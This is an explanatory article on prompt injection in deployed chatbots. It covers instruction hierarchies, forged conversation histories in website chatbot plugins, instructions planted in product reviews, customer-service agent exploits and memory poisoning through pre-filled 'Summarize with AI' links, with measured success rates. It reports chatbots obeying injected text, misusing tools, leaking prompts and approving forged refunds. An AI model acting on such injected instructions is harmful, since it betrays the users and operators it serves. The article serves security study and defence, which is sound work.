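# Prompt injection in deployed chatbots: how it gets in, what it does to answers and recommendations, and how often it is used

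## How outside text can become an instruction to a chatbot

Prompt injection is text that a chatbot receives as ordinary input or data but follows as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or the company that deployed it. The text can arrive in a typed message, a web page, a product review or a saved note, and it does not need to contain computer code. Chatbots run on large language models, which produce text by continuing the text they receive. These models take instructions in the same everyday language as everything else they process, so an outsider who can add a sentence to that text has some chance of steering the answer.

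Usually one company, the model provider, trains the language model, and another, the operator, deploys the chatbot and writes its standing instructions. OpenAI fills both roles for ChatGPT, while a shop that adds a chatbot to its website is an operator using another company's model.

### What the model receives

Before each answer, a chatbot's software assembles one long text, called the context, and gives it to the model, although the user sees an exchange between two speakers on the screen. The software splits the context into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next, one token at a time, until the answer is complete.

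*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer et al., 2025), a study of chatbots on public websites, divides the context into the system prompt, the message history and text from external sources. The system prompt comes before the conversation and holds the operator's standing instructions. It often also describes the tools the model may call, such as a web search or a price lookup, and the software adds each tool's result to the context. Many products also have a memory of facts or preferences that the chatbot saved in one conversation and uses in later ones. Many also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software fetches documents that match the question and adds them to the context before the model answers.

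Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot with memory and web search for a good pair of wireless earbuds. By the time the answer begins, the context could hold all of this:

| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Who else could have altered or shaped it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator | Anyone with access to the operator's settings |
| Tool descriptions | The operator or an outside developer | The outside developer, in a later update |
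| Saved memory, such as a note that the shopper commutes by train | The chatbot, from earlier conversations | The shopper, or the author of any text that led the chatbot to save something |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | The shopper and the chatbot | Whoever controls the software that stores and resends them |
| The question about earbuds | The shopper | The author of any text the shopper pasted in, or of a link that filled in the question |
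| Search results | Website owners | The search engine, which selects and shortens them |
| A retailer's product page | The retailer | The manufacturer or marketplace seller who supplied the description |
| Customer reviews on that page | Customers | Anyone able to post a review, including the seller and its rivals |
| Price and stock data from a shopping tool | The retailer | Sellers who fill in the product names and descriptions |

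The shopper wrote one row of this table and part of another, and will probably see little of the rest. The reviews are the clearest case of mixed authorship. The software that fetches the product page treats it as a single document from a known retailer, although strangers wrote half of it. Kaya and colleagues examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites and found that 15 offered tools for loading a site's content without separating the owner's product descriptions from other people's reviews. The chatbot should be able to use a review as evidence about the earbuds without following instructions in it.

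Text on the web does not enter the context merely by existing, since search and ranking steps first decide which passages the model gets.

### How labels give some text more authority

Products mark each piece of the context with special tokens that label its role as system, user, model or tool. In early systems, these labels alone did little to make models treat the sources differently. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave an operator's system prompt the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties. They proposed training models to rank the system prompt above the user, and the user above web pages and other third-party content, and tried this on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

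The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. If an operator has set up a shopping assistant and a shopper asks for the answer in Spanish, the request fits the assistant's purpose, so the model should comply. Wallace and colleagues call such an instruction aligned. An attempt to turn the shopping assistant into a gardening helper is misaligned, and the model should ignore it, or refuse if it cannot otherwise proceed.

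The researchers built training examples for both aligned and misaligned instructions. For aligned instructions, they split a compound request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts and placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy. The model learned to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For misaligned instructions, it learned to answer as if the lower-ranking instruction were absent. For web pages, the researchers simplified the task by treating every instruction as misaligned.

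A blanket rule against following lower-level instructions would be simpler, but it would stop the chatbot from doing what users ask, because their requests are also lower-level instructions. Even with the selective training, the models sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

The idea of an instruction hierarchy has since become standard. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an order of trust over system, developer, user and tool instructions, where "developer" means roughly what "operator" means here. OpenAI ranks instructions in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that every instruction has an authority level, and that users and operators can override defaults such as tone but not the hard rules.

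The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, required models to treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information by default. Zvi praised this rule in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. The October 2026 revision extends the guidance to memory and other context. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that a model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. If a chatbot's memory suggests that a shopper likes one brand but the shopper now asks for another, the chatbot must follow the request.

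These documents describe how models are meant to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the Spec, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because models sometimes generalise from their training in unintended ways.

### Why the labels are not a boundary

Older systems faced a similar problem and largely solved it. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes a telephone network that carried voices and control commands on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands. From the 1980s, the commands travelled on a separate channel, and whistling had no effect. Databases face a similar attack called SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form field and carelessly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's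 entry separately so that the database never interprets the entry as a command.

Language models have no separate channel for instructions. Role labels are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label, and a model follows them only because it was trained to. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls this the central difference from SQL injection and writes that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Training a model to prioritise instructions, marking data as data and scanning for attacks all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He advises operators to limit what a chatbot can do if an injection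 succeeds.

Experiments on models' internal activity point the same way. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity which label a passage carried. When they then tested text written like a user's but labeled as tool output, the internal activity still looked like that for user text, with a probability of 87.6% in one model. In 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the injected instruction succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

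Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary does not exist in the model's internal representations. That may be too strong as a description of behaviour, because labels do affect how often injected instructions work. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, injected instructions got chatbots to carry out unauthorised tasks in 0–25% of cases when the software kept the roles properly separated, and in 25–100% when it did not. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) suggests that this is because ordinary training data already teaches a model that text under the system label is almost always followed, so software that puts a stranger's text under that label gives it the operator's authority. Even with correct labels, models can give too much weight to a user's request that conflicts with the system prompt, as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes. Measurements of how often current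 chatbots resist vary widely.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct injection, the user is the attacker and sends the instruction to the chatbot. The target is normally the operator, as when a visitor gets a shop's earbud assistant to write software at the shop's expense. In indirect injection, somebody places the instruction in material that the chatbot reads, such as a web page, a review or a tool result. The attacker may have no access to the chatbot. The target is often the user, but it can also be the operator. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to get past a recruiter's screening system.

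Some cases fall between direct and indirect injection. A shopper may paste text from a website into the chatbot, or open a link that fills in the question. The instruction then arrives in the shopper's own message, as in a direct injection, but an outsider wrote it and the shopper is the victim, as in an indirect one.

Publishers also define prompt injection differently, which affects any count of attacks. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by a third party, someone other than the user or the AI, so it excludes direct injection. Kaya and colleagues include both direct and indirect injection, following the security foundation OWASP.

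Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse the two. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past the model provider's safety rules, for instance to obtain help with a crime. It requires only a user and a provider, with no operator or outside document. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI security, objected to using the same word for both. His definition of prompt injection, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires an application that joins a developer's trusted text to someone else's untrusted text. The same wording can still work as both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

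Persuasive or false content is also distinct from prompt injection. Suppose a fake review claims that a pair of earbuds runs for forty hours on one charge, and the chatbot recommends them for that reason. The reviewer has deceived the chatbot, as they might a person, but has not given it an instruction. In a prompt injection, the reviewer would tell the chatbot to recommend the earbuds, whatever their merits. The fake review would work just as well on a chatbot that perfectly separated instructions from data. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of changing web content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. It can use honest improvements, false claims or injected instructions, so evidence that GEO works is not by itself evidence of prompt injection.

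### Where the idea came from

The security company Preamble says in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* that it privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Public discussion began that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, was given a sentence to translate and instead followed a command inside it. Warning the model about such tricks in the prompt did not prevent this. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the problem by analogy with SQL injection. He pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and users' text into a single string. He at first hoped for a fix like SQL's parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data, but added in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible,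 with the models then available.

Those early cases were direct injections. In one, members of the public got a recruitment company's Twitter bot to reveal its instructions and post a threat against the president.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and showed it on products in real use. Their main target was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read whatever page a user had open in the Edge browser. They placed instructions in parts of a page that visitors do not see. Depending on the instructions, Bing Chat tried to get the user's name, promoted a fraudulent link or misreported search results, and in most cases it kept following them for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat's filters did not stop text from a page that they would normally have stopped in the chat window.

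Injected instructions worked less well on GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, where they lost much of their effect inside larger programs. In a mock chat application with a simple memory, the model saved part of an injected instruction and followed it again after a reset, once the user asked it to check its saved notes. None of these demonstrations included success rates over many trials.

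### What counts as evidence

Greshake and colleagues tested Bing Chat on pages stored on their own computers, to avoid placing instructions on the public web. The chatbot read the instructions and obeyed them, and no member of the public was involved. Reports of prompt injection often blur such differences, so it helps to separate four findings, each of which needs its own evidence. With the earbuds they look like this:

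- **Planted:** a review page contains an instruction meant to make chatbots recommend a certain brand. Anyone who inspects the page can establish this.
- **Read:** the passage with the instruction entered the context of a chatbot answering a shopper. The page's presence in search results does not prove it.
- **Obeyed:** the chatbot recommended the brand because of the instruction. Showing this takes a comparison with the same question and the same page minus the instruction, since the brand may be a natural choice.
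- **Somebody affected:** a real person bought the wrong earbuds, lost data or otherwise bore a consequence.

A scan of the web can find thousands of planted instructions without showing that any chatbot obeyed one, and the instructions that chatbots reliably obey in laboratory tests may never have been used outside the laboratory.

Experiments on obedience mostly report either the success rate, which is the share of trials in which the model did what the injected instruction asked, or the hit rate, which is the share in which a given product appears among the top recommendations. In an invented example, a chatbot is tested 200 times on a clean page and 200 times on a page with an instruction to rank brand A first. If it ranks brand A first in 60 of the trials with the instruction, the success rate is 30%. But if brand A also came first in 40 of the clean trials, the instruction raised its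 share of first places by only 10 percentage points. If the brand reaches the top three in 50 clean trials and in 90 with the instruction, its hit rate rises from 25% to 45%.

A rise from 25% to 45% is a gain of 20 percentage points, or 80% relative to the starting value, so the same result can look small or large depending on how it is expressed. Guo and colleagues trained a model to respect the instruction hierarchy and raised its average robustness on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. They report this as a gain of 10.0%, meaning percentage points. The relative gain is about 12%, and the failure rate fell by 63%, from 15.9% to 5.9%.

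## Instructions sent by users to customer-service chatbots on websites

Anyone who opens a company's website can type to its customer-service chatbot, so direct injection requires no special access. A visitor might want the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, do unrelated work at the company's expense or misuse a tool the company has connected to it. The most detailed evidence comes from Kaya and colleagues' study of 17 third-party plugins that small businesses and organisations use to add a chatbot to their sites. The site owner, who is the operator here, installs the plugin, writes a system prompt or picks a template, and chooses a language model. Skills and custom chatbots, by contrast, are selected by users themselves.

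Seven of the plugins work only with WordPress, a widely used system for building websites, and the other ten work on any site. The researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of the plugins' code. They found it on 10,417 sites in August 2024 and on 17,474 in April 2025, including those of local governments, universities and international airports. They visited 200 of these sites in September 2024 and got answers from chatbots on 125. The study left out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk and Intercom, which the researchers considered less prone to the flaws they were looking for.

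### How a message reaches the model

With a WordPress plugin, the visitor's browser normally sends each message to the website's server, which forwards it to the model provider, and the provider charges the site owner's account for the answer. With the other ten plugins, the browser sends the message to the plugin company, which forwards it and charges the site owner a regular fee.

The model does not retain messages between answers, so other software has to store them and supply them again each time. Three of the plugins hold this history in a connection that stays open for the whole conversation. Others store it on a server or use a storage feature from the model provider. Eight keep it in the visitor's browser, which sends some or all of it back with every new question.

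### Forged conversation history

Visitors can change what their browsers send. The eight plugins that stored the conversation history in the browser did not check whether it had been altered when it was sent back. About 8,000 of the sites in the August 2024 count used one of these plugins.

A visitor could therefore rewrite the chatbot's earlier replies or invent new ones. On an earbud shop's site, for example, a visitor could send a conversation history in which the chatbot had already agreed to help with programming. Seven of the eight plugins also accepted invented messages with the system label, which is meant for the operator. The shop's real system prompt remained in the context, but the model had a second set of instructions with the same apparent authority.

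A visitor who can choose a message's label can defeat the instruction hierarchy without any clever wording. The more faithfully a model is trained to follow its operator, the more faithfully it will also follow a forged operator message. Site owners were unlikely to notice, because none of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in its dashboard.

Kaya and colleagues tested the flaw on 300 randomly chosen live sites that used the most common plugin. A plain request for the system prompt worked on 1% of them. A request backed by a forged operator message worked on 56%, and one backed by a forged chatbot reply worked on 55%. At least one method worked on 219 sites (73%). The researchers could not see the real system prompts, so they counted an answer as a leak if it had at least three sentences that read like an operator's instructions. A model can make up such text, but 76% of the collected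 prompts closely followed known templates, so most were probably genuine.

The leaks did little damage because most of the prompts contained nothing sensitive. But they show that live chatbots have obeyed forged instructions, which a test on a laboratory copy cannot establish.

### What strict system prompts prevented

To measure the effect of each design choice, the researchers built a simulated shop chatbot for a water bottle brand. They ran it on 11 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, a mini version of each and o4-mini from OpenAI; Claude Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from Anthropic; and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro from Google. Each injected instruction was for the chatbot to reveal its system prompt, write a short program, or post an outside link in a Slack channel that a whole company could read.

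The chatbot had one of three system prompts. The lenient one told it to act as a sales agent but set no firm limits on other tasks. The strict one told it to refuse anything unrelated to its role, and a third added an explicit ban on programming. The lenient and strict prompts each followed a template used by about a third of the prompts from live sites. The researchers ran every combination ten times on each model. They drafted five wordings for each aim and kept the one that worked best in early trials, but did not try more advanced attacks.

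| Aim | System prompt | Typed as a visitor | Forged chatbot reply | Forged operator message (OpenAI models only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | Lenient | 28% | 41% | 54% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% | 60% |
| | Strict, with programming ban | 1% | 42% | 60% |
| Write a program | Lenient | 10% | 59% | 98% |
| | Strict | 0% | 38% | 62% |
| | Strict, with programming ban | 0% | 15% | 24% |
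| Misuse the Slack tool | Lenient | 37% | 48% | 30% |
| | Strict | 38% | 67% | 40% |
| | Strict, with programming ban | 37% | 71% | 60% |

The last column covers only the five OpenAI models, because Anthropic and Google accept only one system message, at the start of a conversation. On those models, with the lenient prompt, requests for a program never succeeded when a visitor simply typed them, but they succeeded 52% of the time with a forged reply and 98% with a forged operator message.

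Kaya and colleagues report that forging messages makes attacks three to eight times as successful. They give a success rate of 25–100% for unauthorised tasks when role boundaries are broken. The forged operator messages in the table fit that range, but the success rate of forged chatbot replies fell to 15% under the programming ban. The success rates are more informative than the multiple, which means little where typed requests never worked.

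Some of the averages depend on very few models. Typed requests for a program succeeded 11 times in 110 attempts under the lenient prompt, and ten of those successes came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. (The paper's text puts this rate at about 20%, but its counts come to 10%.) With only ten attempts per model, a model that complied a quarter of the time on average would still have about a 6% chance of resisting all ten.

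Even so, each stricter prompt reduced the success rate for programming, and the explicit ban reduced it most. Most site owners evidently want such limits, since about 97% of the prompts collected from live sites included an instruction to refuse questions outside the chatbot's purpose.

### Why the same prompts did not protect tools

Stricter prompts did not reduce misuse of the Slack tool, probably because sending notifications was part of the chatbot's job. It was supposed to post in a particular channel whenever a visitor mentioned certain topics. The injected instruction changed the channel and the topic but was still a request for a notification, so a rule against unrelated tasks did not clearly apply.

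With forged operator messages, misuse rose from 30% to 60% as the prompt became stricter. The increase came entirely from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while GPT-4.1 mini became more resistant, so this does not show that strict prompts generally make tools less safe.

Some models misused the tool without any forgery, when the instruction arrived as an ordinary visitor's message. The three Gemini models did so in all 90 attempts. Claude Haiku 3.5 also misused it every time, while the two Sonnet models almost never did. The five OpenAI models together misused it twice in 150 attempts. On this task, the OpenAI models were much safer than Gemini, provided that the plugin kept the visitor's text labeled as the visitor's.

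Rules written for the tool itself worked better. The researchers had a language model rewrite the tool instructions to include explicit limits, such as using only the channel and topics that the operator had set. Attack success rates in the repeated experiments fell by 40–75%. The programme committee that accepted the paper for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy cautioned that these defences might not hold against attackers who adapt to them. Having the software set the channel, so that the model cannot choose where to post, would be more dependable and would follow David C's advice to limit what a chatbot can do.

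The question matters more as website chatbots gain tools. The most common plugin added them in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 chatbots with tools switched on. Of these, 43 could search the web and 42 had tools that the site owners had set up, such as order tracking. The researchers did not test the owners' tools because doing so could have changed real orders or accounts.

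### Customer reviews as a second way in

The plugins also leave chatbots open to indirect injection, since 15 of the 17 can load customers' reviews along with the operator's text. To find out how often customers' text reached real chatbots, Kaya and colleagues picked 100 online shops with a working chatbot from the most common plugin. Thirty-six of the shops displayed customer reviews on their product pages. The researchers asked each of these shops' chatbots about a particular customer's complaint, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

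The 13% figure measures only what chatbots read. The researchers planted nothing on these sites and did not look for instructions that others had planted. The true share may be higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots refused to discuss individual customers. Every shop in the sample used the same plugin, so the figure may differ for the other plugins.

The researchers tested whether the chatbot on their simulated shop would obey instructions planted in a product review. They added a review with an instruction to search the web for a rival brand and show the shopper the results. A shopper then asked an innocent question about the product. The researchers had worded the review so that the retrieval step would select it, so the success rates apply only to cases where the chatbot had read the instruction.

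The success rate depended heavily on where the plugin put the retrieved text. The instruction succeeded in 6–13% of attempts, depending on the system prompt, when the text was under the tool label, which models are trained to give the least weight. The rate was 32–41% when the plugin added the same text to the end of the system prompt. With the lenient prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 followed the instruction once in ten attempts when the text was under the tool label and nine times in ten when it was in the system prompt.

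Several smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 3.5, never obeyed text at the end of the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models obey it more often because they are better at following whatever the system prompt contains. If so, switching to a more capable model could make a badly designed plugin less safe.

Seven plugins gave retrieved text the operator's label, and only one gave it the safer tool label. Marking the text as data with tags helped somewhat, mostly with OpenAI's models.

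A forged history affects only the conversation of the visitor who forged it, although a tool can spread the damage further. A review stays in the chatbot's collection of documents and can reach every later shopper who asks about the product. The researchers therefore built a program that finds the parts of a web page containing visitors' text, so that an operator can leave them out. It found the right parts on 30 pages from ten shops, wrongly flagged one other part, and cost about five cents a page. If reviews are left out, however, the chatbot can no longer tell shoppers what other customers thought.

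### What the plugin developers changed

A plugin can easily prevent forged history by keeping the conversation on a server, or by attaching a cryptographic signature to each message so that the server can detect any change. Kaya and colleagues reported the flaw to all eight developers in October 2024, and four replied within three days.

The developer of the most common plugin moved the history to its server by December and introduced stricter prompt templates that ban programming. The researchers think the ban was a response to abuse that customers had reported. This is the study's only sign that real visitors had been misusing the chatbots, and it is indirect.

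The developer of the second most common plugin acknowledged the problem but said some of the plugin's features depended on being able to modify messages. The plugin now records a warning when it detects a forgery, but it remained vulnerable. The other six had not fixed the flaw when the paper appeared in November 2025. Together, the seven unrepaired plugins were on about 5,700 sites in the April 2025 count. The researchers also told the two largest developers about the problem with customer reviews, and neither had acted on it.

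The models have changed more than the plugins since the study. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists all three of the Claude models in the study as retired, the last of them in June 2026. OpenAI now recommends newer models in place of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, but developers can use the older ones until 14 January 2027, so some website chatbots may still run on them. The success rates in the study therefore describe an older generation of models. But the flaw in the plugins does not depend on the model. When a visitor sends a message with the operator's label, a newer model still has no way to detect that the visitor wrote it.

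### Chatbots run by larger companies

Large companies have made similar mistakes in their own chatbots. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) describes a test of the train operator's chatbot by Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners. Eurostar's filter checked messages and signed the ones it approved, but the server verified only the latest message's signature, so a visitor could alter earlier messages. Donald used this to obtain the system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He could also make the chatbot place web code of his choosing in his own chat window.

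Donald first reported the problems in June 2025 and got no answer for weeks. Eurostar fixed them before he published his findings. He had not accessed anyone else's data, and according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, the company had not connected the chatbot to its customer database.

People disagree about whether such findings count as vulnerabilities. The critique *eurostar chatbot analysis* objects that Donald demonstrated no unauthorised access, unauthorised action or concrete harm, and that several of his warnings concerned things the chatbot might be able to do in future. This is a fair description of what he showed. The chatbot obeyed his instructions, but nobody else was affected. Still, the missing check was a real fault, and it would have become more serious if Eurostar had later given the chatbot access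 to bookings.

Prompt injection can do more harm when the website has another weakness. Researchers testing Lenovo's customer-service chatbot combined prompt injection with a flaw in how the site displayed answers. This made it possible to steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, according to OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025). Lenovo has since repaired the flaw.

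The most serious examples involve chatbots that can act on customers' accounts. Inti De Ceukelaire is a founding member of Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, in which businesses pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. He presented his tests of customer-service chatbots at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe chatbots that could be made to:

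- send a fraudulent email to a customer from the company's real support address
- give a customer's account details to somebody else
- accept a forged message as the company's approval for a $4,200 refund
- offer shoppers a discount code that did not exist, after reading about it in a forum comment
- pass on a login code for one of the company's own accounts with another service.

The forged approval resembles the forged histories in the plugin study, since the attacker's text appeared in the record as an earlier message from the company. The discount code got in the same way as the customer reviews, when the software collected a stranger's comment along with the company's own help pages. If the comment only made a false claim, this was deception rather than prompt injection.

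Companies paid more than $50,000 for the findings, which De Ceukelaire had gathered over a few weekends. The sum suggests that they took the reports seriously, but it does not measure the danger of prompt injection alone, because in several cases the company's software failed to check who had sent an email and treated the attacker as the customer. A chatbot that then hands over the customer's details is following a request that would be legitimate if the customer had sent it. A proper identity check would help here, but better resistance to injected instructions would not. The account takeovers through Meta's AI support also raise the question of which part of the system failed.

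Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also question whether human approval makes these systems safe. In some of their examples, an employee reviewing a message would see harmless text while the chatbot received different text. Approval is then of limited use unless the employee sees both the text the model received and the exact action it is about to take.

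## Instructions in pre-filled links and saved memory

Most major chatbots accept a prompt as part of a web address, so a link on any website can open a visitor's own chatbot with a message already written. Publishers use such links for buttons labeled "Summarize with AI". Some of these messages also include an instruction to remember the publisher as a trusted source.

Suppose a shopper is reading a blog post on an earbud maker's website:

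1. The shopper clicks the button. The link opens the chatbot, where the shopper is already logged in, and fills in the message.
2. The chatbot receives the message, either immediately or once the shopper presses Enter.
3. It summarises the post and may also save a note that the maker is a trusted source on earbuds.
4. Weeks later, the shopper asks which earbuds to buy, and the chatbot's software adds the note to the context.
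5. The chatbot may then favour the maker, although the blog post is no longer in the context.

Security researchers call it memory poisoning when an outsider gets unauthorised instructions or false facts into a chatbot's memory. The outsider can also do this through a document or web page that the chatbot reads.

The product determines whether the shopper can read the message before the chatbot acts on it. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* describes the prompts as running immediately in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. But Oasis Security's *PromptFiction* found that links to Claude's website only fill in the message box, and the user still has to press Enter. Links to Claude Desktop, the version installed on a computer, sent the message automatically until Anthropic changed this. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes an earlier flaw on Claude's website, which Anthropic has also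 fixed, that could hide part of a pre-filled message from the user.

### Why the chatbot treats the request as the user's own

The pre-filled message reaches the model labeled as a user message, as if the shopper had typed it. Models give user messages more authority than web pages, and a request to remember a company rarely conflicts with the system prompt. Memory features exist to carry out such requests. *How ChatGPT memory works, reverse engineered*, published by LLMrefs, a company that promotes these buttons, explains that ChatGPT saves what the user asks it to remember or confirms in conversation. This rule keeps users in charge of their chatbot's memory, but it also helps anyone who can write a message in their name. LLMrefs gives the rule as the reason the buttons are effective.

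Pre-filled links fall between direct and indirect injection, and Reflectiz points out that they bypass defences aimed at retrieved text. A model that ignored every instruction in web pages could still follow one in a pre-filled link. Refusing every request to remember a shop would be a poor solution, because some shoppers want that. But the chatbot's software can detect whether a message came from a link, so it could ask for confirmation before saving anything.

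Vague rules about what to save add to the problem. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that system prompts often tell a model to save "relevant" or "important" information, which leaves the model to interpret those words. A note about a good source on a topic the user just read about could easily qualify.

### What Microsoft counted

In February 2026, Microsoft published a study of companies that use this route to promote themselves, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Its security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence a chatbot's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one was a security company.

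Every prompt included wording meant to make the effect last. The published examples typically combine a request for a summary with a request to remember the company as an authority on some topic. The most aggressive prompts were written to save whole passages of marketing copy, including product features.

Microsoft traced the practice to tools marketed to website owners as a way to "build presence in AI memory". It named CiteMET, a free code package for adding the buttons to a site. An earlier version of Microsoft's post also named AI Share URL Creator, a web page that generates the links. These tools make the technique about as easy for a company to adopt as installing a plugin.

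The study shows that companies planted these instructions. It does not report how many people clicked the links, how often a chatbot saved the request or how often a later recommendation changed. Microsoft demonstrated the method on a fictional website, which then appeared in a chatbot's saved memories as a trusted source, but a single demonstration can't show how often the method works. Microsoft says that the effect varied by product and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its own chatbot, Copilot. The harms it describes are hypothetical, such as a business that fails after its owner invests the company's reserves in cryptocurrency on a poisoned chatbot's advice.

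Microsoft's count of 31 companies comes from email traffic, but most of the buttons are on websites, so it gives little indication of how many sites use them. Microsoft also does not give the total number of AI-related links it reviewed, so readers cannot calculate what share carried such a request.

Some later accounts overstated Microsoft's findings. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) says "over 50 companies", but Microsoft reported 50 prompts from 31 companies. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* says the instructions permanently skew recommendations, which Microsoft did not measure. Reflectiz, which sells a service for detecting such links, found the buttons still in use on live sites in August 2026. It illustrates their effect with sample answers but does not report how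 often chatbots saved the request.

### Whether saved entries change later answers

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest measurements, though for documents instead of links. In the experiments, a user gave a chatbot a document containing an instruction to save a false memory, such as a preference for a certain brand. The researchers tested 500 pairs of documents and false memories meant to change what the chatbot said, and 200 more meant to change what an AI agent did.

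They compared a simple instruction inside a fake user review with one that a language model had improved through repeated trials. They then started new conversations, without the document, to see whether the false memory came back and affected the answers. Another language model judged the results. These are the figures for memories meant to change what the chatbot said, when the model itself decided what to save:

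| Model | Saved after the fake review | Saved after the optimised instruction | Affected the answers, related topic | Affected the answers, unrelated topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% | 42% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% | 54% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% | 69% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% | 83% | 5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% | 78% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% | 85% | 6% |

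The last two columns cover only conversations in which the false memory had entered the context. When a separate model chose which memories to retrieve, it picked the false one in 90–95% of conversations on a related topic and 3–8% of those on an unrelated topic. With all the steps combined, the optimised attack succeeded in 41–74% of related conversations, depending on the model.

A false memory about earbuds would therefore mostly affect answers about earbuds, which contradicts Reflectiz's claim that one click biases every future answer. Those are still the answers the earbud maker would want to influence.

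The results for saving to memory do not carry over well to pre-filled links. The GPT and Claude models almost never obeyed the fake review, perhaps because models are trained to distrust instructions in documents. A pre-filled link presents the request as the user's own, so the low figures do not show that models would refuse it. The high figures are also a poor guide, because they come from optimised wording, while the prompts Microsoft published are plain requests.

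The results for later conversations are more relevant because a saved note can have the same effect however it got into memory. But the researchers' method could also reword a false memory to make it more likely to be retrieved, so a marketer's note might be retrieved less often.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack on live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in their experiments, these rates don't measure how often an average attempt would succeed.

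Whether a false memory was saved depended on the product's design as well as the model. GPT-5.5 saved nearly every false memory in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, but fewer in setups modelled on Claude and Gemini. This fits Microsoft's remark that the effect varied between products.

Adding rules to the system prompt helped some models much more than others. For Kimi K2.6, the best-performing rules cut the rate of saved memories from 95.0% to 3.4%, and the rate was still only 3.0% when the attack was adapted to those rules.

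A different set of rules, which the researchers refined automatically, cut the rate to 6.2%, but the adapted attack raised it back to 64.6%. All of these rules concerned text from outside the conversation, so they would not clearly apply to a message that appears to come from the user.

### The comparison with a bookmark

In *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack*, Yesilyurt (2025), the marketer behind CiteMET, called the method "SEO for AI memory" (SEO is search engine optimisation). He suggested that online shops promote the buttons before Black Friday, so that customers' chatbots would already have the brand in memory when the sales began. He showed screenshots of visits from chatbots but no comparison with similar pages without the buttons.

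Berry's company maintains the code package. His post, *CiteMET grows your LLM traffic with AI share URL buttons* (2025), compares the method to building an email list and advises against manipulative prompts, such as those telling a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions. Both posts predate Microsoft's study.

Casey Markee, a consultant to food and lifestyle bloggers, later gave a fuller defence in Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*. He argues that a pre-filled prompt is closer to a bookmark than to prompt injection if the user can read, edit or ignore it. The saved note affects only that user's chatbot and does not retrain the model. Markee rejects hidden instructions and says users should be able to see exactly what a button does.

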